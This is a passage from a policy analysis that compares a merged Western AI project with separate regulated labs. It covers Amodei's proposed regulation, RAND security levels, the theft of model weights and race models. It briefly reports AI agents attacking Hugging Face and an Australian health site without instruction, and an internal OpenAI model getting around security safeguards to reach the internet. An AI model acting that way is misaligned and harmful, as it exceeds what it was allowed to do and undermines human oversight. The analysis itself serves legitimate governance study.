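Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, without being asked. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators; common standards and limits on pace among labs in democratic countries; and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He warned that parts of the second step would be legally difficult without government support.

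His second essay, on 30 November, turned this into principles for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

- Labs would assess risks before they start to train a frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before they release it, and would publish serious incidents.
- The government, or outsiders it licensed, would test and audit models, and the authorities could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
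- Evaluators would have employee-like access by law.
- Labs would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- Safety and security standards would rise with capability, and the authorities could halt training or deployment at a lab that fell short.

A lab could keep working with its older models during the wait, so a 90-day rule would delay it by less than 90 days. Suppose, for illustration, that the next generation needs 180 days of research at the old pace and that the new model doubles the pace. A lab that used the new model immediately would finish in 90 days. Under the rule, it would do half the work in the first 90 days and the rest in 45, finishing after 135 days, a delay of 45 days.

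In general, if the new model makes research $s$ times faster, a wait of $w$ days delays the lab by $w(1 - 1/s)$ days, provided the lab does not finish before the wait ends. If $s$ is 10 instead of 2, the 90-day wait delays the lab by 81 days. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI speeds up research most, which is when Amodei worries most. Anthropic has begun a voluntary trial with a wait of 14 days, which would delay it by only seven days if $s$ is 2. Amodei calls the trial a small first step, which seems right.

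A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab could pass each threshold only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. In the same statement, OpenAI defended competition between many companies, so it offered these limits as a way to keep the labs separate.

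OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. A single number would be easy to compare between labs that follow the same test procedure. But perplexity mostly reflects pre-training, and further training can make a model much better at hacking, for example, while hardly changing the score. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity and would have to rely heavily on them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out larger gaps. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that did not.

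Amodei's plan is the stronger alternative to a merger because it gives a regulator power to stop a lab. OpenAI's two principles could become part of such a law, but on their own they leave each lab unsure about the others.

### The federal bills and Australia's plan

Voluntary steps won't produce general compliance, and Amodei argues that only a law will, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But at the start of December 2026, his principles were still an outline. The three bills he backs by name (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) are part of his answer to competition from China and would not require an American lab to test a model or protect its weights.

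The closest thing to a detailed text is the framework Anthropic published in June, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Labs would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and meet security requirements for model weights. They would also have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, under a system that rates and assigns evaluators so that labs cannot choose a lenient one. This would fix the accord's worst flaw, which is that companies can choose their own evaluators. The government could also block risky models.

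Any federal bill also has to settle *preemption*, meaning whether it overrides state laws on the same subject. States have led AI regulation so far. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states may exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed every rule. If Congress instead passed weak rules and barred stricter state ones, the labs could be less regulated than they are now. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and finds that calls for restrictions are growing, so a law in 2027 is plausible, but no one can yet predict its content.

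Well-written rules might still achieve little. Mowshowitz supports the five principles but doubts that audits and risk reports will constrain labs much. His best evidence comes from California, where the law SB 53 already regulates frontier labs. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with it and kept a separate one of its own. He interprets the first as written for the law and the second as the one "for real". If a lab that campaigns for regulation does this, a less willing lab could do worse.

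Australia's plans show that the first binding rules could come from outside the United States. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government announced on 10 November that every frontier AI company operating in the country would have to maintain security controls, admit independent evaluators and report incidents quickly. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The same day, the government released recommendations from a review of how OpenAI agents had got into an Australian government health website. It has not yet said when the rules would start or which models they would cover. Australia can threaten a lab's Australian sales but cannot easily stop a training run in Texas, so its law would affect release and reporting more than the pace of development.

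### Tools that would limit a leader's power

Some advocates want a merger because they fear one lab will otherwise pull far ahead and dominate the rest. Forethought suggests three tools that would deal with this risk while keeping the labs separate.

One option is to require every lab to get approval from a central body before it trains a significantly more capable model. The body would have the most useful power of a single project, which is the power to delay training at every lab, without having any models of its own. Amodei's regulator would have a similar power, but it would let training go ahead unless a lab failed its standards.

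Forethought would also require the leading lab to sell cheap access to models close to its best. The leader then couldn't keep its abilities to itself or charge whatever it liked, and a hospital or a small software company could use nearly the best AI available.

The boldest tool is to make the leader sell rivals the weights of older models trained with a tenth of the *effective computing* used for its best one. Effective computing includes gains from better algorithms as well as more chips. The rule limits the gap in effective computing, however fast progress is. If the leader's effective computing grew tenfold every year, for example, a rival could always buy a model about a year behind. If it grew tenfold every six months, the model would be about six months behind.

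These sales would also make racing less tempting, because a winner that had to share would gain less. In the earlier example of labs deciding whether to rush, this could bring the 5-point prize back down to 3, so trust between the labs would matter again.

Selling weights also has drawbacks. Each sale puts a copy in another company's data centre, where it might be stolen. If rivals can catch up by buying weights, the leader also has less time to spend on safety before they do. Selling access is much safer, so an assessor should include it in the comparison case before the sale of weights.

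### Whether one project is inevitable

All this would be irrelevant if the labs were going to merge anyway. Some people argue that they will, and that it is better to design a good merger now than to end up with a bad one. Forethought agrees that an inevitable merger would be worth designing early, but rejects the three arguments that a merger is inevitable.

The economic argument is that training will become so expensive that only one developer can afford it. Forethought replies that a second firm can survive if revenue is more than twice the cost of training. Suppose a frontier model costs $40 billion to train and the whole market brings in $100 billion. One firm would make a profit of $60 billion. Two firms that split the market equally would each take in $50 billion and make a profit of $10 billion, so a second firm has a reason to enter. With three, each would take in about $33 billion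 and lose nearly $7 billion. The market would need $120 billion of revenue to support three firms.

The example favours the second firm by assuming that competition leaves total revenue unchanged and that the two firms split it evenly. Competition usually lowers prices, and if it cut total revenue to $70 billion, each firm would take in $35 billion and lose money. The condition should therefore be that revenue with two firms competing exceeds twice the cost of one firm. A newcomer that won only 30% of the original $100 billion would also lose money. The number of firms the market can support can also change over time. If training costs tripled while revenue doubled, the market would bring in $200 billion and each firm would need $120 billion to cover its costs, leaving room for only one.

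Forethought concedes that one project might be more efficient even where the market supports two, because two firms spend $80 billion on similar models. It replies that markets are not always efficient, that competition may produce enough innovation to justify the extra spending, and that the law discourages monopolies. Only the point about innovation is a reason to think two firms are better, since the others explain why two might persist even if they were wasteful.

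In 2026 investors were still funding several frontier developers. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, in the largest sale of shares in history, while competing with OpenAI and Google. This is good evidence that costs will not soon force a merger, but it does not prove that revenue will cover the spending. Investors can be wrong, and they can fund a losing competitor for years.

The second argument is that AI which improves itself will give one lab a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so great that nobody can resist it. Forethought takes this risk seriously but thinks that outside oversight, cheap access and the sale of weights could make it very unlikely if governments implemented them well. So far, the narrow gaps between the leading American labs also count against a runaway lead. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Amodei says progress became drastically faster from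 about the summer. If progress doubles in speed, a three-month lead covers as much progress as a six-month lead did before, so the gap in capability could widen even if the gap in months stayed the same.

The last argument is that governments will take over AI for national security. Forethought answers that they can get involved through defence contracts and partnerships instead. Consistent with this, the White House made an accord with six companies in 2026 and left them separate. A serious attack or accident might change that quickly, so government action is the most likely route to a single project. None of the three arguments shows that a merger is inevitable, and advocates still have to show that it would be better than the alternatives.

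### Comparing an ideal with a reality

The usual mistake is to compare the best version of one's own plan with the ordinary version of the other. Advocates of a merger compare today's labs and their voluntary accord to a merged project with superb security, patient leaders and firm public oversight. Opponents compare a secretive state monopoly to separate labs under a strict and competent regulator.

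Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of someone stealing a frontier model's weights within two years is 30% with the labs as they are, 18% under a realistic law and 8% under an ideal one. A realistic merger would bring it to 15% and an ideal merger to 5%. The fair comparison is between the realistic merger and the realistic law. By that measure, merging lowers the risk by three percentage points, which a small increase in some other danger could outweigh. An advocate who compared the ideal merger with the labs as they are would find a gain of 25 points, and an opponent who compared the realistic merger with the ideal law would find a loss of seven.

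Someone deciding which plan to campaign for also has to consider how likely each is to happen. Suppose the law has a 40% chance of passing and the merger has a 10% chance of happening, and that the labs stay as they are if the campaign fails. Campaigning for the law then reduces the expected chance of theft by 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 percentage points, while campaigning for the merger reduces it by 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 points, even though the merger would be safer once in place.

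The result changes if Mowshowitz's doubts about enforcement are correct. Suppose labs met the letter of the law but the risk of theft fell only from 30% to 27%. Campaigning for the law would then be worth 0.4 × 3, or 1.2 points, and campaigning for the merger would be worth more on this measure. Advocates of a merger would therefore have a stronger argument if they showed that regulation would fail in practice than if they pointed out how little labs are required to do today.

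## Estimate the effect on the theft of model weights

A merger can reduce theft by removing some ways to reach the weights and making the others harder to use. It can also give thieves a stronger reason to try. An estimate has to cover both effects, so it should start with how a theft would work and how well the labs can already stop one.

### How someone could steal a model

RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and listed 38 methods of stealing weights. It found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets.

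The most familiar way to steal weights is to break in over a network. An attacker exploits a software flaw, steals a password or finds an extra, unprotected copy of the weights. The attack can start on a computer that doesn't hold the weights. A breach at LastPass, a password manager, began with an outdated media program on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix was released. States also collect *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the software's maker, and can use the same one against many targets.

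A foreign intelligence service may not need to break in if it can bribe or blackmail an engineer, or place its own candidate in a job. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that states are recruiting insiders and using deceptive remote-job schemes to reach American AI technology, and that most technology companies' background checks are not good enough to stop them. An attacker can also go through a lab's suppliers, by tampering with its equipment, corrupting outside code that the lab builds into its own software, or stealing from a contractor who has access.

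RAND stresses that strength in one area of security does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a lab with excellent network defences can still lose its weights if an attacker bribes an engineer.

Frontier model weights take up terabytes, which helps defenders because a lab can install hardware that limits how fast data leaves the machines holding them. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying a two-terabyte model would take 23 days, giving the lab that long to notice. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work and whether they would hinder legitimate users.

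According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a thief running a stolen model would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage labs to release models safely.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers defined five *security levels* by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

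| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Log-ins with more than a password; records of access |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, insiders and industrial spies | Few people with access; software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
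| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network for the weights; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND's researchers thought level 5 was not yet possible and expected that labs would need help from the national security community to reach it. They also thought that protecting a model at level 5 while selling access to it would need new technology, because the model has to run on machines that customers can reach. A merged project would have the same problem if it sold access, but it could cut its network off completely if it only did research.

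The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2, but not about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. This disagreement is a reason to ask advocates who promise that a single project would reach level 5 which of these experts they believe.

### What the labs have reached

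Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024) that no company met level 3. *Security*, an undated presentation by a specialist, estimates that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. The speaker adds that no lab publishes this information.

The latest figures come from the Financial Times, which reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the story relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not confirm it. Mehta's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* summarises the same story as placing both labs below level 3, so an assessor should check the original wording before quoting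 a level. None of these accounts gives a level for Google.

The companies' statements broadly fit the reported level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which Anthropic promised strong protection against criminal groups, corporate spies, its own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic left protection against theft by "state-level adversaries" to a higher standard it expected to need later. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, Anthropic responded to the December story by conceding that it must invest more against advanced state threats, while OpenAI said it has many layers of protection and uses AI in its defences.

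If the reported level is right, the two labs can probably keep out most criminals but not a state that makes a serious effort to break in. The labs have improved their security since 2024, but their models have also become more valuable and better at hacking.

Most known incidents have involved stolen secrets or unauthorised access to models. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and obtained information about its technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* regards a case at Anthropic in April 2026 as more worrying. Unauthorised users reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. Reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights, but the case shows that outsiders can get in through a supplier. An American court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's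 benefit, including hardware designs and training software.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND's researchers counted at least one leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably two, involving models from Meta and Mistral. The two findings are compatible because someone who already has access can leak a model without breaking in.

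The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that nobody has stolen weights, because skilled attackers often stay hidden for years and the public never hears of most state operations. According to The Washington Times (2024), Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI had heard from an insider that a lab's security official was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. But a spy agency that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it out of public rankings.

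China can also gain capabilities without taking any weights. In *distillation*, someone sends a model thousands of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. In April 2026 the White House accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, and Anthropic named three Chinese labs, according to The Next Web. One of them, DeepSeek, had exchanged more than 150,000 messages with Anthropic's models. A merger might help a little, because a distiller banned by one lab could no longer go to another. But a single project that sold access would still have to tell distillers from other customers.

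### The case for merging

The simplest argument for a merger is that it would shrink the part of the attack surface that grows with the number of projects. It would also eliminate the weakest lab, which matters because a criminal who wants any powerful model will look for the easiest one to steal. Some labs promise to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public promise about security.

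A merger would also pool the labs' money. Much of the work for the higher security levels, such as designing special hardware or searching for zero-days before an enemy finds them, costs about the same whether it protects one model or several. One project could pay for it once, from a budget larger than any single lab's.

A single project would also avoid the problem that a lab with strict security falls behind less careful rivals. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that security level 3 suits current models, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them, but that only level 5 would give assurance of safety. It still advises even a careful company against adopting level 5 unilaterally, partly because the company would fall behind.

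The strongest argument for a merger is probably that the government could help protect the weights. A single project would work closely with the government and could use its most secure facilities, its personnel checks and its intelligence about what foreign agencies can do. Level 5 security probably requires the government's help.

### A bigger target

A single project would also be the most attractive target for theft in the Western world. Forethought expects attackers to try harder, and perhaps sooner, before the project's defences were in place.

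RAND's security levels 4 and 5 differ mainly in the priority a state gives the operations they have to stop. Leading states can carry out more than a hundred of level 4's standard operations a year, but they run only a handful of level 5's top-priority ones. If merging made the project a top priority, it might need level 5 just to be as safe as a separate lab at level 4.

That argument depends on how hard states are already trying to steal weights. If OpenAI or Anthropic is a top target today, a merger would not provoke much more effort. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that China-related hacking rose 150% in 2024 and that some industries faced three times as many attacks as the year before. Attackers were therefore increasing their efforts without a merger, although these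 figures cover many industries and don't show how much of the hacking targeted AI labs.

Earlier attacks are a problem because strong protection takes a long time to build. According to War on the Rocks (2025), secure data centres and supply chains take years, while models improve in months. As a hypothetical example, if the new project had a 40% risk of theft in its first year, while it was still building its secure sites, and 5% in each of the next two, its risk over three years would be 46%. A separate lab with a steady 10% risk each year would have a three-year risk of 27%, even though the project would be safer from the second year on.

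### Staff and sites

A merger does not necessarily shrink the part of the attack surface that grows with staff and buildings. Forethought points out that if the single project were much larger than the separate labs combined, its attack surface could even be larger than theirs.

A merger could reduce the total number of people with access to model weights and still leave each model more exposed. If four labs each gave 50 people access and a merged project gave it to 120, the total would fall from 200 to 120, but the number who could steal any one model's weights would rise from 50 to 120. RAND's experts disagreed about how far labs should cut the number of people with access. Some said that weights could not be secure unless it fell to the low tens, while others said that a cut of that size was unnecessary or unworkable.

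Research secrets are even harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A lab can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but its techniques are in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know all of it.

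A merger makes it harder to compartmentalize knowledge. It is attractive partly because researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could share what they know, and the more they share, the more a single defector can take. The project could keep its teams apart, but then it would lose some of the benefit of merging.

The risk of theft also depends on which plan is adopted. MacAskill's project would put half its data centres outside the United States, which would help allies restrain the US government but let thieves target data centres in more countries. Under the plan for a project that only pre-trains models, more than five companies would adapt them. If each company received the weights, thieves would have at least as many places to steal them from as they do today. The project could avoid this by letting the companies adapt the models on its own machines.

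### Protecting several labs

The government could also protect separate labs. Defence contractors already must safeguard classified information under a national programme, and they have not had to merge to do so.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants and chemical facilities, to design four approaches for AI. It rates a law with compulsory standards highest for security and best able to defend against states. A regulator would inspect the labs, have government teams try to break in, and penalise or suspend a lab that fell short. The law would also burden the industry most. Standards that applied only to labs selling to the government would protect less, because a lab could decline to sell, and an industry certificate would probably be weaker still. With purely voluntary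 cooperation, labs could at least use government break-in tests and staff vetting. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and none of the four approaches exists yet.

Suppose, for illustration, that three labs each have a 5% yearly risk of weight theft and a fourth, careless lab has a 30% risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 40%. A law that brought the fourth lab up to the others' standard would cut this to 18.5% without a merger.

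A defender of merging could reply that the government has a limited number of people who understand state-level attacks. If it has enough to guard one site properly but not four, one project would be safer. Forethought's researchers see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several projects, but they admit they are not security experts and list this among the ways they could be wrong.

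State protection also has a mixed record. RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security, and even the Manhattan Project had spies in it. A government site may well be safer than a lab's, but weights could still be stolen from it.

### Four labs or one

Suppose, for illustration, that four labs each have a 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a year, and that the risks are independent. The chance that there are no thefts is $0.9^4$, about 66%, so the chance of at least one is 34%. The table compares this with a single project at two levels of risk.

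| Yearly chance that thieves get | Four labs | Single project at 15% | Single project at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lab's model | 34% | 15% | 40% |
| The leader's model | 10% | 15% | 40% |

If the single project's weights have a 15% chance of being stolen, merging greatly reduces the risk of proliferation, because a criminal group that would take any powerful model has only one target. But merging increases the risk from a thief who wants only the best model. If the chance is 40% because attackers concentrate on the project, merging increases both risks.

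In general, let $p$ be the risk of theft at each of $n$ labs and $q$ the risk at the single project. Merging reduces the chance of any theft if $q < 1-(1-p)^n$, but it reduces the chance that the best model is stolen only if $q < p$. In the example, a merger with $q$ between 10% and 34% reduces the risk of proliferation but makes theft of the best model more likely.

The 34% is also the risk the single project would face if everyone who would have attacked the four labs attacked it instead, and its defences were no better than one lab's. A critic who predicts 40% has to explain why attackers would do more than change targets, or why the project would be easier to steal from. An advocate who predicts 15% has to show that better defences would more than make up for the extra attention.

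The assumption of independent risks favours merging. A state can use one zero-day, or one corrupted supplier, against every lab. If half of each lab's 10% risk comes from a shared weakness that would expose all four at once, the chance that thieves steal at least one lab's weights is about 23%, so merging has less benefit. If the whole risk came from shared weaknesses, the chance would be only 10%, and a single project with a 15% risk would be worse on both counts.

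The table also assumes that China would want only the leader's model, which biases the comparison against merging. The top labs are nearly level, so a close second might serve just as well. If two labs had models good enough for China, the chance of losing at least one would be 19%, compared with 15% for a single project, so merging would be the better choice against China too. An assessor should therefore estimate how many labs have models good enough for the thief.

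### Why Forethought expects more against proliferation

Forethought thinks that merging would make model weights harder to steal but attackers more motivated to steal them, and that which effect is larger depends on the attacker. Better defences keep out most of the weaker attackers. China is among the most capable attackers, and the race gives it a stronger motive than others have, so it is the most likely to respond to better security by trying harder.

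Suppose ten criminal groups each attack all four labs once a year, and each attack has a 1% chance of success. Suppose also that Chinese intelligence runs two operations a year against the leading lab, each with a 5% chance of success. Each year, criminals would then have a 33% chance of stealing at least one lab's weights, and China would have about a 10% chance of stealing the leading lab's.

Now suppose that a merger cuts the criminals' success rate per operation to 0.1% but China's only to 3%, since a state has better tools, and that both attack the single project three times as often as they attacked each lab. The criminals' chance of stealing the weights falls from 33% to 3%. China's rises from 10% to 17%, because six operations at 3% are more likely to succeed at least once than two at 5%. At these success rates, merging lowers the risk that China steals the leader's model only if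 Chinese operations increase by less than about two thirds.

Different numbers could reverse the result for China. If each Chinese operation had a 1% chance of success against the project's defences, six operations a year would give China about a 6% chance of stealing the weights that year. The dispute about China therefore depends on whether government protection would be far better than what labs have now or only somewhat better. Theft by China would also shorten the American lead, so this part of the estimate matters more.

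### Counting doors

The risk of theft depends on how hard attackers try as well as how many targets they have, but people often consider only the number of targets. An advocate might say that four labs have four sets of servers, staff and suppliers, so merging them would cut the risk from 34% to 10%. This assumes that the single project would be exactly as risky as one lab is today, and so that attackers who had lost three of their four targets would put no extra effort into the one that remained.

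Opponents make the opposite mistake when they consider only that a single project would be a "honeypot" that attracts more attacks. Labs worth hundreds of billions of dollars are already tempting targets, and a project that attracted twice as many attacks could still be safer if each were much less likely to succeed.

The best evidence about attackers would be a record of serious attempts on each lab, including failed ones, with the suspected attacker and method. If the leading lab draws several times as many state operations as the lab just behind it, attackers concentrate on the best target, and a merged project should expect concentrated attacks too. If states attack every frontier lab about equally and already use their rarest tools, they could add less effort after a merger. A state that uses a valuable zero-day on a lab probably considers that lab a top priority, since using the flaw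 risks revealing it.

A jump in attacks on a lab after it took on classified work or announced a much stronger model would also suggest how attackers might react to a national project. To compare defenses, the same expert team could try to break into a lab and into the government site that would replace it. A difference between the results would be better evidence than a promise to reach level 5.

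The labs and the intelligence agencies hold most of this evidence, and neither is likely to publish it. Incident reports of the kind Anthropic proposed in its June framework would help only if they covered failed attempts as well as successful ones. Until someone with access shares the records, the assessor can only estimate the single project's risk as a range, and should check whether the decision would change at any value within it. In the four-lab example, the decision would change at 10% for theft of the leader's model and at 34% for any theft, so a range of 8% to 40% would settle neither question.

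## Estimate the effect on racing among Western labs

To estimate how much more patient a merger would make the labs, an assessor has to work out how strongly rivalry pushes them to hurry today and how much of that pressure would remain after the merger.

### How careful a lab chooses to be

Most labs choose how cautious to be by degrees, such as how many weeks to test a model and how many researchers to assign to safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models this choice as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a level of precaution $s$ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its skill minus its level of precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes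 a disaster with probability $1-s$.

The maximum $\mu$ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If $\mu$ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains an advantage equal to the largest possible skill gap between two teams. If $\mu$ is 6, the advantage is only a sixth of that gap.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the team's *enmity* towards its rivals. At $e=0$, it does not care who wins, and at $e=1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A lab that does not dislike its rivals still has a high $e$ if its investors would abandon it for coming second.

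Suppose there are four labs, with $\mu=1$ and $e=0.5$, and that no lab knows its own skill or its rivals'. If all four take every precaution, each has a 25% chance of winning. A lab that cuts its precautions by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. It values winning 0.5 more than a rival's success, so it gains 0.005. The cut also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster, but only in the quarter of cases where the lab would have won anyway, so it loses 0.0025. Each lab therefore gains by cutting its precautions. As they all cut, winning is worth less, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. The labs stop at $s=0.5$, where the gain equals the loss. Half of all races then end in disaster, and every lab is worse off than if they had all taken every precaution.

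In this case, $s=\mu/(en)$ for $n$ labs, up to a maximum of 1. Halving the enmity $e$ therefore has the same effect on $s$ as halving the number of labs. Two labs with $e=0.5$ would take every precaution, and so would four labs with $e=0.25$. Forethought's proposal to make the leader sell cheap access would lower $e$ without a merger.

### When more labs or more information raise the danger

Labs usually know something about how good they are, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this makes the race more dangerous. A lab that knows only its own skill takes fewer precautions the weaker it is, to make up for its lower skill. If every lab knows everyone's skill, the strongest always wins, and its precautions equal its lead over the runner-up divided by $e$, again up to 1. It therefore takes few precautions when a rival is close behind.

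The table shows what their formulas give for four labs and for two, with an enmity of 0.5. The percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

| What each lab knows | Skill matters little ($\mu=1$): four labs | Two labs | Skill matters a lot ($\mu=6$): four labs | Two labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 68% | 56% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Everyone's skill | 61% | 42% | 15% | 8% |

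Extra labs raise the risk in most of these cases. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each lab knows only its own skill level. In that case only weak labs take risks, and the best of four labs is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

The real labs are probably closest to the bottom left of the table. They can test each other's released models, so they know roughly where they stand, and they are close enough that skipping a few weeks of testing could change the order. Going from four labs to two there cuts the risk from 61% to 42%, which supports merging. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

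A partial merger could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on which labs merge. Suppose everyone knows that three labs have skills of 5.0, 4.9 and 4.6, with $e$ still 0.5. The leader is 0.1 ahead, so it takes precautions of 0.2. If the leader merges with the runner-up, its lead over the remaining lab is 0.4 and its precautions rise to 0.8. But if the two trailing labs merge and pooling their chips brings them up to 5.0, neither side has a lead and the winner takes no precautions.

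The model also applies to OpenAI's decision to publish its progress on perplexity, its preferred measure of capability. If each lab previously knew only its own skill, publishing would lower the risk slightly where skill matters little (from 68% to 61% with four labs) and raise it sharply where skill matters a lot. But the model covers only information about skill. Outside evaluators could supply information about labs' precautions, which might let labs agree to slow down together.

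In the model, a lone project takes every precaution because it has nobody to beat, and complete precautions never fail. Both assumptions make a complete merger look better than it should. A real project could rush to meet a president's deadline, or take great care and still make a mistake.

### Each project as a draw from an urn

In the race model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Another argument for merging applies if any project's AI could cause one. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that might contain one that destroys civilisation. In this argument, each project that builds AGI draws a ball, and some balls are AIs that would turn on people. If one bad ball is enough for a catastrophe, the world should draw as few as possible, even if no lab is racing.

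If each of three labs has an 8% chance of building such an AI, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.92^3$, or 22%. A single project with the same 8% chance would cut the risk by almost two thirds.

But the labs' failures are probably not independent, because the labs train similar models by similar methods and hire each other's researchers. Amodei wrote in his September essay that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Several labs had similar trouble within a few months, which suggests a shared cause. It could also mean that every lab is quite likely to fail, in which case a single project would be too.

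Suppose half of each lab's 8% risk comes from a flaw in the methods they all use, which would affect every lab at once. The chance of at least one dangerous AI is then about 15% instead of 22%, so merging removes about 7 percentage points of risk instead of 14. If all of the risk comes from shared methods, merging removes none of it.

The number of draws depends on the number of models as well as the number of projects. If three labs each train one frontier model a year and the merged project uses their pooled chips to train three, the number of draws stays the same. An advocate who relies on the urn argument should therefore say how many training runs the project would be allowed.

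In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers work, and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He also argues that well-built AI is among the best defences against AI that someone else built carelessly. If he is right about defence, one lab's success partly protects everyone from another lab's failure. Mowshowitz grants that good practice prevents most problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei only asserts that the risks of far more capable AI can be made very small.

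The urn argument doesn't depend on a fixed chance of building a dangerous AI, but the merged project's chance has to be estimated separately. If the project was less rushed than today's labs, its chance might be 3%. If it inherited the habits of the most careless lab, its chance might be 25%, which is higher than the combined chance for the three separate labs.

### What the labs did in 2026

Anthropic's policy change in February is the clearest sign that rivalry affects what a lab will promise. Its earlier policy implied that it would stop training and releasing models if it could not make them safe enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that promise, citing a "collective action problem". The company argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its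 ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that commitments made alone did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The change is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for pressure that it expected. The old promise also had an exception, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. For some time, a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. They already doubted that the company would ever pause. They add that Anthropic had a motive for the change unrelated to rivals, since the old rules discouraged it from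 admitting that a model had crossed a threshold that triggered expensive safeguards.

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, and the change mostly affects future ones. It now recommends protection against theft by states, at about RAND's level 4, for the whole industry. Williams and Freund expect Anthropic to adopt such measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The leader in the race model behaves much like this when everyone's skill is known.

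OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure and used the claim to argue for shared standards, so the claim deserves some caution. It is easier to believe OpenAI's complaint that it increasingly has to make serious safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. That kind of doubt makes rushing attractive.

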